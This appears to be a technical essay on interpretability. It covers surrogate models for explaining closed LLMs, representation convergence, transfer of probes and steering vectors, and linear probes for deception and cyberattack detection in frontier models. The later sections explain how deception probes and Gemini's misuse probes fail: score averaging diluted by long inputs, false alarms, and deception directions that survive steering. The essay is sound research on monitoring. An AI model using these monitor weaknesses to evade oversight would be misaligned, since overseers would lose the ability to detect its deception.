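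They also proved that, under some assumptions about smoothness and about how influence fades with distance, two models must have similar patterns of influence if their logits stay close under small changes to the input. This doesn't guarantee that one model is a good surrogate for the other, because the measure of influence has no sign and so can't distinguish a sentence that pushes towards "Yes" from one that pushes towards "No". The measure also describes tiny changes to a token's internal representation, whereas deleting a sentence is a large change.

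### Why fixing the right answer changes the comparison

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates how differently the models reason. For Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity on BoolQ is 0.66 over all questions. When the questions are grouped by correct answer, fidelity is only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other.

To see why, imagine two models whose log-odds average +5 when the right answer is "Yes" and −5 when it is "No". Around those averages, each varies with a standard deviation of 3, and the two variations have nothing to do with each other. If both answers are equally common, the correlation over all questions is

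$$r = \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.74$$

so $r^2$ is 0.54. Within either group it is zero. The models agree about which answer is right, and that alone produces a respectable prediction fidelity.

Attributions don't get this bonus. Each one subtracts two log-odds for the same question, so the +5 or −5 cancels. The medians over all 55 pairs behave accordingly:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction | Attribution | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
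|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Right answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Right answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The order reverses in the last two rows, partly because of the selection. If both models answer "true" correctly, both log-odds are positive, and only the models' confidence is left to compare. Models seem to differ a good deal in confidence, even when they rely on the same sentence. Chlenski and colleagues present the reversal as a diagnostic and keep the comparison over all questions as their main result.

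Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing between candidate surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, the rankings by prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity correlated at 0.94. The model that best predicts the target's answers is therefore probably the best available source of explanations, though its explanations may be poor.

### Which questions a surrogate gets right

The average of 0.4 mostly reflects a mix of questions where the surrogate is good and questions where it is useless, rather than mediocre performance throughout. The team examined GPT-4o through Qwen 2.5-14B, its best open surrogate, and sorted the BoolQ questions by what they call "support".

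Support measures how strongly a model's answer rests on a single sentence of the passage. To calculate it, a researcher reverses the sign of each sentence's attribution if the model answered "No", so that a positive number always means the sentence favours the model's answer. The highest resulting value is the support. In the earlier museum example, the model answered "Yes" and the attributions were 1.79 and −0.75, so the support is 1.79. The calculation uses only the surrogate, so a researcher can do it before querying the target.

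On the one-third of questions with the highest support, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 47% on the rest. On the high-support questions, a sentence picked at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match 63% of the time. Much of the 82% agreement therefore requires no language model. Qwen's attributions do add information about how strongly each sentence influenced GPT-4o. Within a question, their sizes explained 61% of the variation in the sizes of GPT-4o's attributions, while the number of shared words explained 26%.

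The pattern held for all six closed targets, with 76–86% agreement on high-support questions and 43–53% on the others. Llama 3.1 8B worked almost as well as Qwen as the surrogate. Two closed models matched each other only 78% of the time on Qwen's high-support questions, so an open surrogate is hardly worse there than a second closed model would be.

The surrogate's confidence can't be used in place of support. When the team sorted questions by how far Qwen's log-odds were from zero, the match was 57% in the top third and 61% in the rest. A model can assign high probability to an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

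The split is sharp only for questions that the surrogate answered "true", which make up over 80% of the high-support questions. In BoolQ, a sentence in the passage usually states the fact that makes an answer "true", but a "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which leaves no sentence to delete.

The other exception is errors, which are often what people most want explained. When a target answered wrongly, the two models' top sentences matched on 66–80% of high-support questions if Qwen made the same mistake, but on 40–49% if Qwen answered correctly. Shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option far more often than chance, and more accurate models do so more. A researcher can limit the analysis to errors that the surrogate repeats.

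### Two studies with much higher figures

*AttriBoT* (2024) reports that leave-one-out attributions from Llama 3.1 8B have a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and that attributions from a 1-billion-parameter model have a correlation of 0.88. The squared correlations are 0.88 and 0.77, compared with a median of 0.450 for Llama 3.1 8B and the three larger Llamas in Chlenski and colleagues' data.

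The two studies measure different things. In *AttriBoT*, both models score a response that the large model has already written, so the small model never has to choose an answer. The questions also come with distractor paragraphs from Wikipedia, so most sentences have almost no effect on either model. If both models respond to the same few relevant sentences, their scores will correlate highly. Qwen did well as a surrogate for GPT-4o in roughly the same situation.

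Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that small Qwen models can produce explanations of GPT-4o with over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made from GPT-4o itself. They used LIME, which makes a thousand copies of the input with random parts left out, then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's answer from what remains. Fidelity is how often that formula predicts GPT-4o's answer on altered inputs. On exam questions, the formula fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B's answers predicted GPT-4o's answer 80.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the formula fitted to GPT-4o's own answers.

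Many changes to an input leave the answer unchanged, so a formula can score well on this test even if it ranks the words differently from GPT-4o. The result is therefore consistent with the low attribution fidelity, and it shows that rough agreement can be good enough in practice. When Liu and colleagues used a small model's explanations to decide which examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts, they achieved 91% of the compression that GPT-4o's own explanations allowed. Surrogates did worse on subjects such as chemistry, possibly because those questions need precise calculation.

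### How solid the numbers are

Chlenski and colleagues tested how much two models' attributions agree when neither model is using the content of a sentence. They shuffled one model's attributions among segments that had the same role and position and for which both models had given the same answers. The $r^2$ was still 0.175 after shuffling, compared with 0.451 before. Nearly all of the remaining agreement came from deleting the question, which moves every model away from its answer. On passage sentences alone, $r^2$ was 0.017 after shuffling and 0.404 before, so 0.404 is the better estimate of agreement about content.

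Random variation in the API explains very little of the shortfall. The team ran every model five times and used the differences between runs to calculate that the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could reach at most 0.913. Correcting for this noise would raise the median from 0.451 to 0.455.

Missing scores are a bigger concern. The hosted models returned only the 19 most likely tokens, and if "false" wasn't among them, the log-odds were undefined. The team dropped these cases on BoolQ, so the results omit the questions on which closed models were most certain. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, this removed about a quarter of the segments. Filling in an extreme value instead would have cut attribution fidelity between open and hosted models from 0.404 to 0.165. That drop is mostly an artefact, because the extreme value gives every missing segment a huge effect, whatever its real effect.

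Deleting text can also produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, and two models may respond to them differently. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, raised this objection to methods that erase one token at a time. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) confirmed that inputs with erased words are often abnormal for an instruction-tuned model, while inputs in which an editing model has replaced the words are not.

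This objection applies more to the word-level figure of 0.168 than to the sentence-level one, because removing a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) argues that substituting another sentence would probably give similar results to removing it. Nobody seems to have checked this for surrogates. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes the software that Chlenski and colleagues used to divide up the prompts, recommends larger units where single tokens make no sense alone. The drop at word level was just as large between open models, whose outputs are exactly repeatable, so noise can't explain it.

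Agreement was even lower when the team replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives on 400 ANLI questions. The mean similarity between models' predictions rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but the models agreed at only 0.092 on the shifts that the new prompts caused. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 on this test but agreed at only 0.095 on the shifts. So a surrogate may be worthless for questions about instructions even if it is acceptable for questions about evidence in a passage.

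All of these results come from classification tasks and use first-token probabilities with no prior reasoning, so they may not hold for free-form text or for models that reason before they answer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are also several generations old, and this study doesn't show how well Kimi K3 would explain GPT-6 Astra.

### What a low score rules out

Suppose a single table of numbers $A$ converts the surrogate's final internal state into the target's on every prompt, so that $z_T = A z_S$. Suppose it also matches up the two answer directions, so that $A^{\top} v_T = c\,v_S$ for some constant $c$. Then

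$$\ell_T = (A z_S)\cdot v_T = z_S \cdot (A^{\top} v_T) = c\,\ell_S$$

and the same holds for every attribution. Both fidelities would be exactly 1. An attribution fidelity of 0.45, well below the noise ceiling, therefore shows that no such $A$ exists for the pair.

Two models with a low score might still represent the passage similarly and differ only in how they turn it into an answer. The conversion between the models might also be non-linear, or use one table for some kinds of input and another for the rest. Chlenski and colleagues allow for this last possibility and conclude that a low score "need not imply deep representational divergence".

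Close agreement between two models' outputs also doesn't guarantee that their internal states are similar. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes ordinary language models. If two of these models assign identical probabilities to every possible next token after every input, then, under a mild condition, a linear map converts one model's final states into the other's. If the probabilities are only nearly identical by the usual measure, such a map is no longer guaranteed.

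The proof by Nielsen and colleagues constructs pairs of models that both give almost all the probability to the same token. How the models rank the remaining tokens barely affects the usual measure of how close their outputs are, so two models can count as close even though their internal states are arranged quite differently. The researchers found something similar in real image classifiers. They also define a stricter measure, based on differences between log-probabilities, and closeness on that measure guarantees similar internal states.

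Even perfect attribution fidelity would not show which mechanism a model uses, since two models could connect the Colosseum to Rome through different internal steps and still have the same attributions.

### Checking a surrogate before relying on it

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring a surrogate's validity separately for each claim. Their recommendation and the other results above suggest the following procedure.

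1. **Fix the claim first.** As *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues, an attribution score has no meaning of its own until someone specifies the question. "Which sentence influenced the whole reply?" and "Which earlier word led to this one?" can have different answers for the same text. Choose an intervention that fits, such as deleting evidence for a claim about evidence or changing instructions for a claim about instructions.

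2. **Choose a candidate by its predictions.** Run several open models and the target on a few hundred prompts from the intended use, and keep the one with the highest prediction fidelity.

3. **Measure attribution fidelity on the content.** Delete sentences of the passage and leave the question and instructions alone. Report the result separately for each right answer. Reword or replace some of the sentences as well, to see whether odd inputs affect the result.

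4. **Find the floor and the ceiling.** Shuffle the attributions to see how much agreement is left, run the target twice to see how well it agrees with itself, and count the missing scores. Also test a trivial method such as word overlap. A surrogate that can't beat it adds nothing.

5. **Screen individual prompts.** Liu and colleagues use a surrogate's explanation only if both models give the same answer, and only after a statistical test on up to 50 examples has shown that its explanations are at least 90% as faithful as the target's own. Support is a useful further filter. Where it is low, treat the explanation as a guess.

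6. **Test claims about internals on the target.** Compute cross-level fidelity for the internal signal in question. Then use the surrogate's internals to predict how the target will respond to a new change in the prompt, and make that change. A successful prediction is still indirect evidence.

7. **Repeat the check when the target may have changed.** Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave identical results in five consecutive runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from two months earlier.

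For Claude and GPT-6 Astra, the researcher has to estimate the target's attributions by counting sampled answers, which would be expensive for hundreds of attributions. A cheaper test is to delete the sentence that the surrogate ranks highest, separately delete another of similar length, and compare how often each deletion changes the target's answer. Sampling 100 answers each for the original prompt and the two edited versions takes 300 calls per prompt, which is enough to detect only large effects.

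## What different models share internally

A surrogate would be much more useful if its internal states matched the target's up to a change of coordinates. Researchers could then find a probe or steering vector in an open model and translate it for use in another. Attribution agreement between open and closed models is low, which rules out an exact linear translation that also preserves how the models read out their answers. An approximate translation might still transfer some findings.

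### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows on a wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene. If a vision model and a language model both learn about the scenes behind their data, they should represent those scenes in similar ways.

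Activations from two models usually differ in length and have unrelated coordinates, so they can't be meaningfully compared number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. For each item, they listed the $k$ items with the most similar activations in each model, then calculated the fraction of the $k$ items that appeared in both lists. Averaged over all items, this fraction is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models.

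Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had neighbourhoods more similar to each other's than the weak models did. The comparison between vision and language used Wikipedia images for the vision models and the images' captions for the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the similarity.

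Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why different models' representations converge. The more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger models are also more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The reasons apply to general-purpose models, and the team doesn't expect them to hold for specialised systems.

The highest score between language and vision was only 0.16. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image-caption pairs, the settings a later study adopted from this one, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. So 0.16 is far above chance, but fewer than two in ten neighbours match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper, calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no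 consensus on what the models are converging to.

### Does similarity grow with size?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent growth in similarity is a statistical artefact. They identify two ways common comparisons favour large models.

A model's width can inflate its similarity scores. Many measures compare the whole arrangement of the data at once. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. With a limited number of items, even unrelated models get a CKA score above zero, and the excess grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two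 with 80 layers each allow 6,400, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

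so a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. Better models agree more on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the whole arrangement converges is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast may not be only between local and global structure.

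The dispute matters for interpretability because steering vectors and linear probes rely on directions that mean roughly the same thing throughout the activation space. If two models share only neighbourhoods, one model's space could be a warped version of the other's, and a steering vector translated between them might work for some prompts and point the wrong way for others. The language models that Gröger and colleagues tested (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) are also several generations old.

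### Features across models and training runs

Sparse autoencoders allow a more specific comparison, since researchers can check whether two models have features for the same concepts. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single autoencoder that serves several models. An adapter for each model translates its activations into a common space, where the autoencoder activates 32 of its 32,768 features. Given the same input, any two of the four models used in training shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 when measured as shared features divided by all features active in either model. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a model the autoencoder was not trained on. One of the shared features responds to cardinal numbers and another to nationalities.

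This is good evidence that a common vocabulary of features is possible. Some of the overlap presumably comes from the adapters, which are meant to align the models' activations. The overlap also doesn't show that the models use the features in the same way.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They took separate autoencoders for two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 model, each with 16,384 features, and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's feature directions to the 2B model's. The total error was about 114, much lower than for tables of random numbers, and they call this strong evidence that the two feature spaces are linearly related.

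I don't think this result supports that conclusion. Autoencoder features normally have length 1, so 16,384 of them have a combined length of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. The 9B model's directions have 3,584 coordinates, and a regression with that many inputs explains about 22% of the squared length even if the two sets are unrelated. The expected error is then

$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113$$

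which is almost exactly what the team found. Their random tables probably did worse only because the numbers in them were larger. Bello and colleagues' steering experiments, described below, don't depend on this comparison.

A more basic problem with comparing separately trained autoencoders is that they can differ even when they come from the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two on identical activations from Pythia 160M, a small open model, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature with one counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7, both for the direction that detects the feature and for the one that writes it back. Only 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the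 figure was 30%.

Comparing more training runs turned up only slightly more matches. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a given one appeared in none of the other eight. Some unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to people may still be absent from another run. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

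A newer study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes this look less serious. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their figure is higher partly because they used a smaller dictionary and compared features only by the direction each one adds to the reconstruction. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

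Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every point in the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Regions should therefore transfer between models more reliably than individual features.

A researcher who can't find a feature in a second model should first check whether it reappears in a second autoencoder trained on the first model. Matches can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, all used the same random seed, so some of their similarity may come from the shared starting point. Even a feature that recurs in every run may still be mislabeled. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic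 Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, points out that models with random weights can score about as well as trained ones on some interpretability measures.

### Fitting a map between two models

Researchers can avoid matching features by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. The method has five steps.

1. **Choose a layer in each model.** Bello and colleagues picked layers at a similar relative depth. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose activations correlated best with it.

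2. **Run both models on the same text and record the activations.** Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens. The models should share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their activations don't line up one to one.

3. **Solve for the map.** Find the table of numbers $A$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the total error over all recorded tokens:

$$\min_{A,\,b} \sum_i \lVert A\,h_{\text{source}}(x_i) + b - h_{\text{target}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

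This is ordinary linear regression with many outputs. For Gemma 2, the 2B model has 2,304 numbers per activation and the 9B model has 3,584, so $A$ contains about 8.3 million numbers.

4. **Check the map on new text.** A map with this many free numbers can fit the recorded activations closely and still fail on others.

5. **Carry the vector or probe across.** A steering vector is usually a difference between two average activations, so the offset cancels and the translated vector is $A v$. The researcher then has to choose a suitable strength for it in the target.

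Probes need a map in the opposite direction. Suppose $w$ holds the weights of a probe trained on the source, and $B h_{\text{target}} + c$ approximates the source's activations. Then

$$w \cdot (B h_{\text{target}} + c) = (B^{\top} w) \cdot h_{\text{target}} + w \cdot c$$

so the translated probe has weights $B^{\top} w$ and works directly on the target's activations. An autoencoder needs both maps, one to read the target's activations and one to write the reconstruction back. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted the two together and penalised them for failing to undo each other.

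A demanding test runs the first part of one model, translates its activations, and uses the other model to finish the computation. Chen and colleagues measured the resulting loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct next token.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
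| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models still predicted text, which would be impossible if the two original models' activations were unrelated, but none did better than the smaller model alone. When Gemma 2B started the computation and Gemma 9B finished it, the correct token typically received about 40% of the probability that 9B alone gave it. Linear maps therefore lose a good deal of information, even between models from the same family.

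### Transfer from compressed copies to different families

Compressed copies are the easiest case because they keep the original model's coordinates, so no map between the two models is needed. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from the main parts of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Autoencoders trained on the original models worked almost as well on the compressed copies as autoencoders trained on the copies themselves. One measure was how well Gemma's predictions are preserved when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The original autoencoder scored 0.852 on this measure, and the new one scored 0.824.

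Compression can still change behaviour. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call software tools, looking for directions in their activations associated with carrying out harmful requests. Copies stored with 4 bits per weight instead of 16 made more unsafe tool calls than the originals in the Qwen and Ministral families and fewer in Llama. Even so, when the team labelled the original's activations using the copy's responses, steering with the resulting directions had nearly the same effect as when they used the original's own responses.

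The next closest case is two fine-tuned versions of one base model. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that autoencoders usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. Similarly, in the comparison of surrogates, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which probably share a base model, had an attribution fidelity of 0.826, the highest of all 55 pairs and far above the median. Current reasoning models go through much more training after the base stage than these models did, so transfer from a base model to its reasoning version may be worse.

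Results are mixed for models of different sizes in one family. Bello and colleagues translated steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The translated vectors made the larger model write about dogs, write in capitals or write in French, and a translated vector that affects refusals worked about as well as one found directly in the 9B model. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the translated and direct vectors had highly correlated effects for most tasks. However, the refusal test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. The team also notes that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with linear maps.

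Chen and colleagues tested the same two Gemma models with vectors that change the language of a reply. The vectors for some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all, and those for more common languages generally transferred better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Probes transferred better between the two Pythia models. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70M model and applied to translated activations was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model.

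Whole autoencoders lost more when translated between models. Translating one from Gemma 2B to 9B raised the share of variance it failed to explain from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that a translated autoencoder can only read and write along 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. In the Pythia pair, starting from a translated autoencoder still reduced the computation needed to train a good one by 30–50%.

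Bonás and colleagues tested larger models, using maps fitted only on harmless requests. They used these maps to transfer the direction associated with unsafe tool calls from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, then subtracted it from the larger model's activations. Unsafe calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral 3 14B and by 35.15 points in Llama 3.1 70B, whose direction came from the 8B model. Performance on legitimate tool use changed by less than three points. Qwen 3.5 27B made too few unsafe calls under the test conditions for the researchers to choose how strongly to subtract the direction.

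The estimated reduction in Llama's unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which language model judged them. Random directions had almost no effect. However, when the team added directions to see whether unsafe calls would increase, a direction built from shuffled labels had a larger effect in Llama 70B than the translated one. So the translated direction may not be specific to unsafe behaviour, even though using it reduced unsafe calls.

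Transfer between model families has the least evidence. Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied transfer only within families and left transfer across families to future work. Different tokenisers are a major obstacle. The shared autoencoder suggests that translation is possible with trained adapters, but showing that active features overlap is an easier test than making a translated steering vector work. Transfer from a Llama model to Claude or GPT-6 would have to work across families and probably also across a large difference in size and training.

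### Similar activations, different behaviour

A map can fit well overall and still miss a direction that affects the answer, because squared error gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose the target's activations have a total variance of 100, of which only 1 lies along the direction that decides between "Yes" and "No". A map could explain 99% of the variance and get that direction completely wrong. This may partly explain why deleting a sentence can have similar effects on different models' activations but different effects on their answers.

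Some kinds of features are also more likely to transfer than others. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences with different content but the same structure. They classed features that stayed active in all versions as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic, such as one for food. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Safety researchers mostly care about semantic features, such as ones for deception. They have to test the feature they need in the target model, because a good average score for a map is weak evidence that this particular feature transferred.

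### Why this doesn't open a closed model

Every map described above needs data from inside both models. The regression requires $h_{\text{target}}$ for each token, and the public APIs for Claude, GPT and Gemini don't return it. Bonás and colleagues list as a limitation that they needed the larger model's activations to fit the map and its responses under steering to choose the steering strength. So an outsider can't use this method to transfer a probe or steering vector from Llama to Claude, however similar the two models are.

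If the API returns log-probabilities, an outsider can fit a much smaller map: a regression that uses the surrogate's activations to predict the target's log-odds, which are one number per prompt. This regression might predict the target's answers quite well, but it would not show where the target represents anything else.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that fits the map using the two models' output vectors instead of their activations. In most cases, steering vectors transferred from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 had similar effects in the 8B version. To use the method on a closed model, an outsider would first have to obtain that model's output vectors, and the known attack for recovering them no longer works on the APIs where researchers demonstrated it. Even with the output vectors, the outsider could not add the steering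 vector to the model's activations.

A developer could fit these maps for its own models, as could an outside researcher with permission to read activations on ordinary text. But anyone with that access can usually train a probe on the target model directly. In Bonás and colleagues' tests, translated directions had no consistent advantage over directions found in the larger model itself. Transfer therefore mainly saves computation or labelled examples for people who already have access.

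## Linear probes and steering in large models

Google and Anthropic train probes on their own frontier models. Anthropic also steers Claude before release to see whether it behaves differently when it is less aware of being tested.

### Reading a direction and adding one

The weighted sum that a linear probe computes from an activation $h$ can be written as a score:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score into a probability, and the researcher picks a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases.

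A difference-of-means vector, the usual kind of steering vector, needs no fitting. For $n$ prompts $x_i^{+}$ that express a concept and $n$ similar prompts $x_i^{-}$ that don't, it is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{-})$$

For one of its vectors, Anthropic contrasted two prompts. One described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described an ordinary conversation with a user. Any other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts also ends up in $v$, so the prompts in a pair should be as alike as possible.

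Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one inhibits it. If someone then applies a probe to the steered activation, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = s(h) + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

Subtracting a steering vector from a model's activations lowers the score of every probe that points in a similar direction, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. Researchers therefore need a measurement other than the probe to tell whether steering removed a belief. Steering also shifts every activation by the same amount, so an activation with no trace of the concept moves as far as one that strongly expresses it, and may end up outside the range the model normally produces.

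### Why probes stay cheap

An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token. The model needs roughly one of each per parameter, so the probe adds about one part in 8.5 million to the computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers per activation, it adds about one part in 2 million. This fraction shrinks as models grow, because parameter count grows much faster than activation length.

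This holds only if the model is running anyway, as it is when a developer monitors its own service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request. Training probes is more demanding because the activations have to be stored or recomputed. One layer's activations for a million-token prompt fill about 16 gigabytes at Llama 70B's width and two bytes per number.

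### Detecting deception

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). It used two simple training sets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consisted of answers to short role-playing scenarios. Apollo then tested the probes on behaviour closer to real misconduct, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

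The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The team still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. That may be accurate enough to select responses for closer review, but not to block them automatically.

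The 1% figure also comes from chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer about fraud, or a story about a liar, could score much higher. Anthropic similarly warns in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that its emotion probes respond to emotions in any character, so a high reading may reflect the emotions of the user or a fictional person.

Better training data is hard to get because nobody has a large collection of responses in which a model is known to have deceived without being told to. A false statement may be a mistake rather than deception, and telling which requires knowing what the model believed. Researchers therefore instruct models to deceive, but a probe trained on those responses may learn to recognise the instruction or the role-play instead of the deception. A request for help with a cyberattack is much easier to label, since an expert can usually judge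 it from the text.

Probes also seem to work better as model size increases, at least among small models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions with reasoning training. The smallest models may not represent deception clearly, or their deceptive arguments may differ less from their honest ones.

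Boxo and colleagues then looked for further directions by training a probe, deleting what it had found, and training another on what was left. Each deletion removes the component of the activation along the probe's weights:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Researchers found that the number of directions encoding deception ranged from 20 in Qwen 3B to nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. A probe therefore finds one of many usable directions, and steering against it can leave plenty of information about deception in the activations.

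Any of these directions may have no effect on what the model does. Later layers may not use the information a probe finds, or may use something else that is correlated with it in the training examples. A steering result is evidence of influence only if random vectors of similar strength don't have the same effect. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that neither interpretability nor black-box methods will give highly reliable safeguards for systems much more capable than people, but it still favours using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

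### What broke when Google put probes into Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and prompts labelled by security experts. They tested the probes on several kinds of data that differed from the training set. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, and it failed almost completely on long inputs. The test prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly harmless code with an attack request inserted. Suppose the request takes up 1,000 tokens that score +4 each, and the other 899,000 tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.994, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

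Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes another. If each token has a chance $p$ of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a probe wrongly flags one token in a million, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. These figures treat tokens as independent. Real tokens are not, so the chances would be lower, but they still grow with prompt length.

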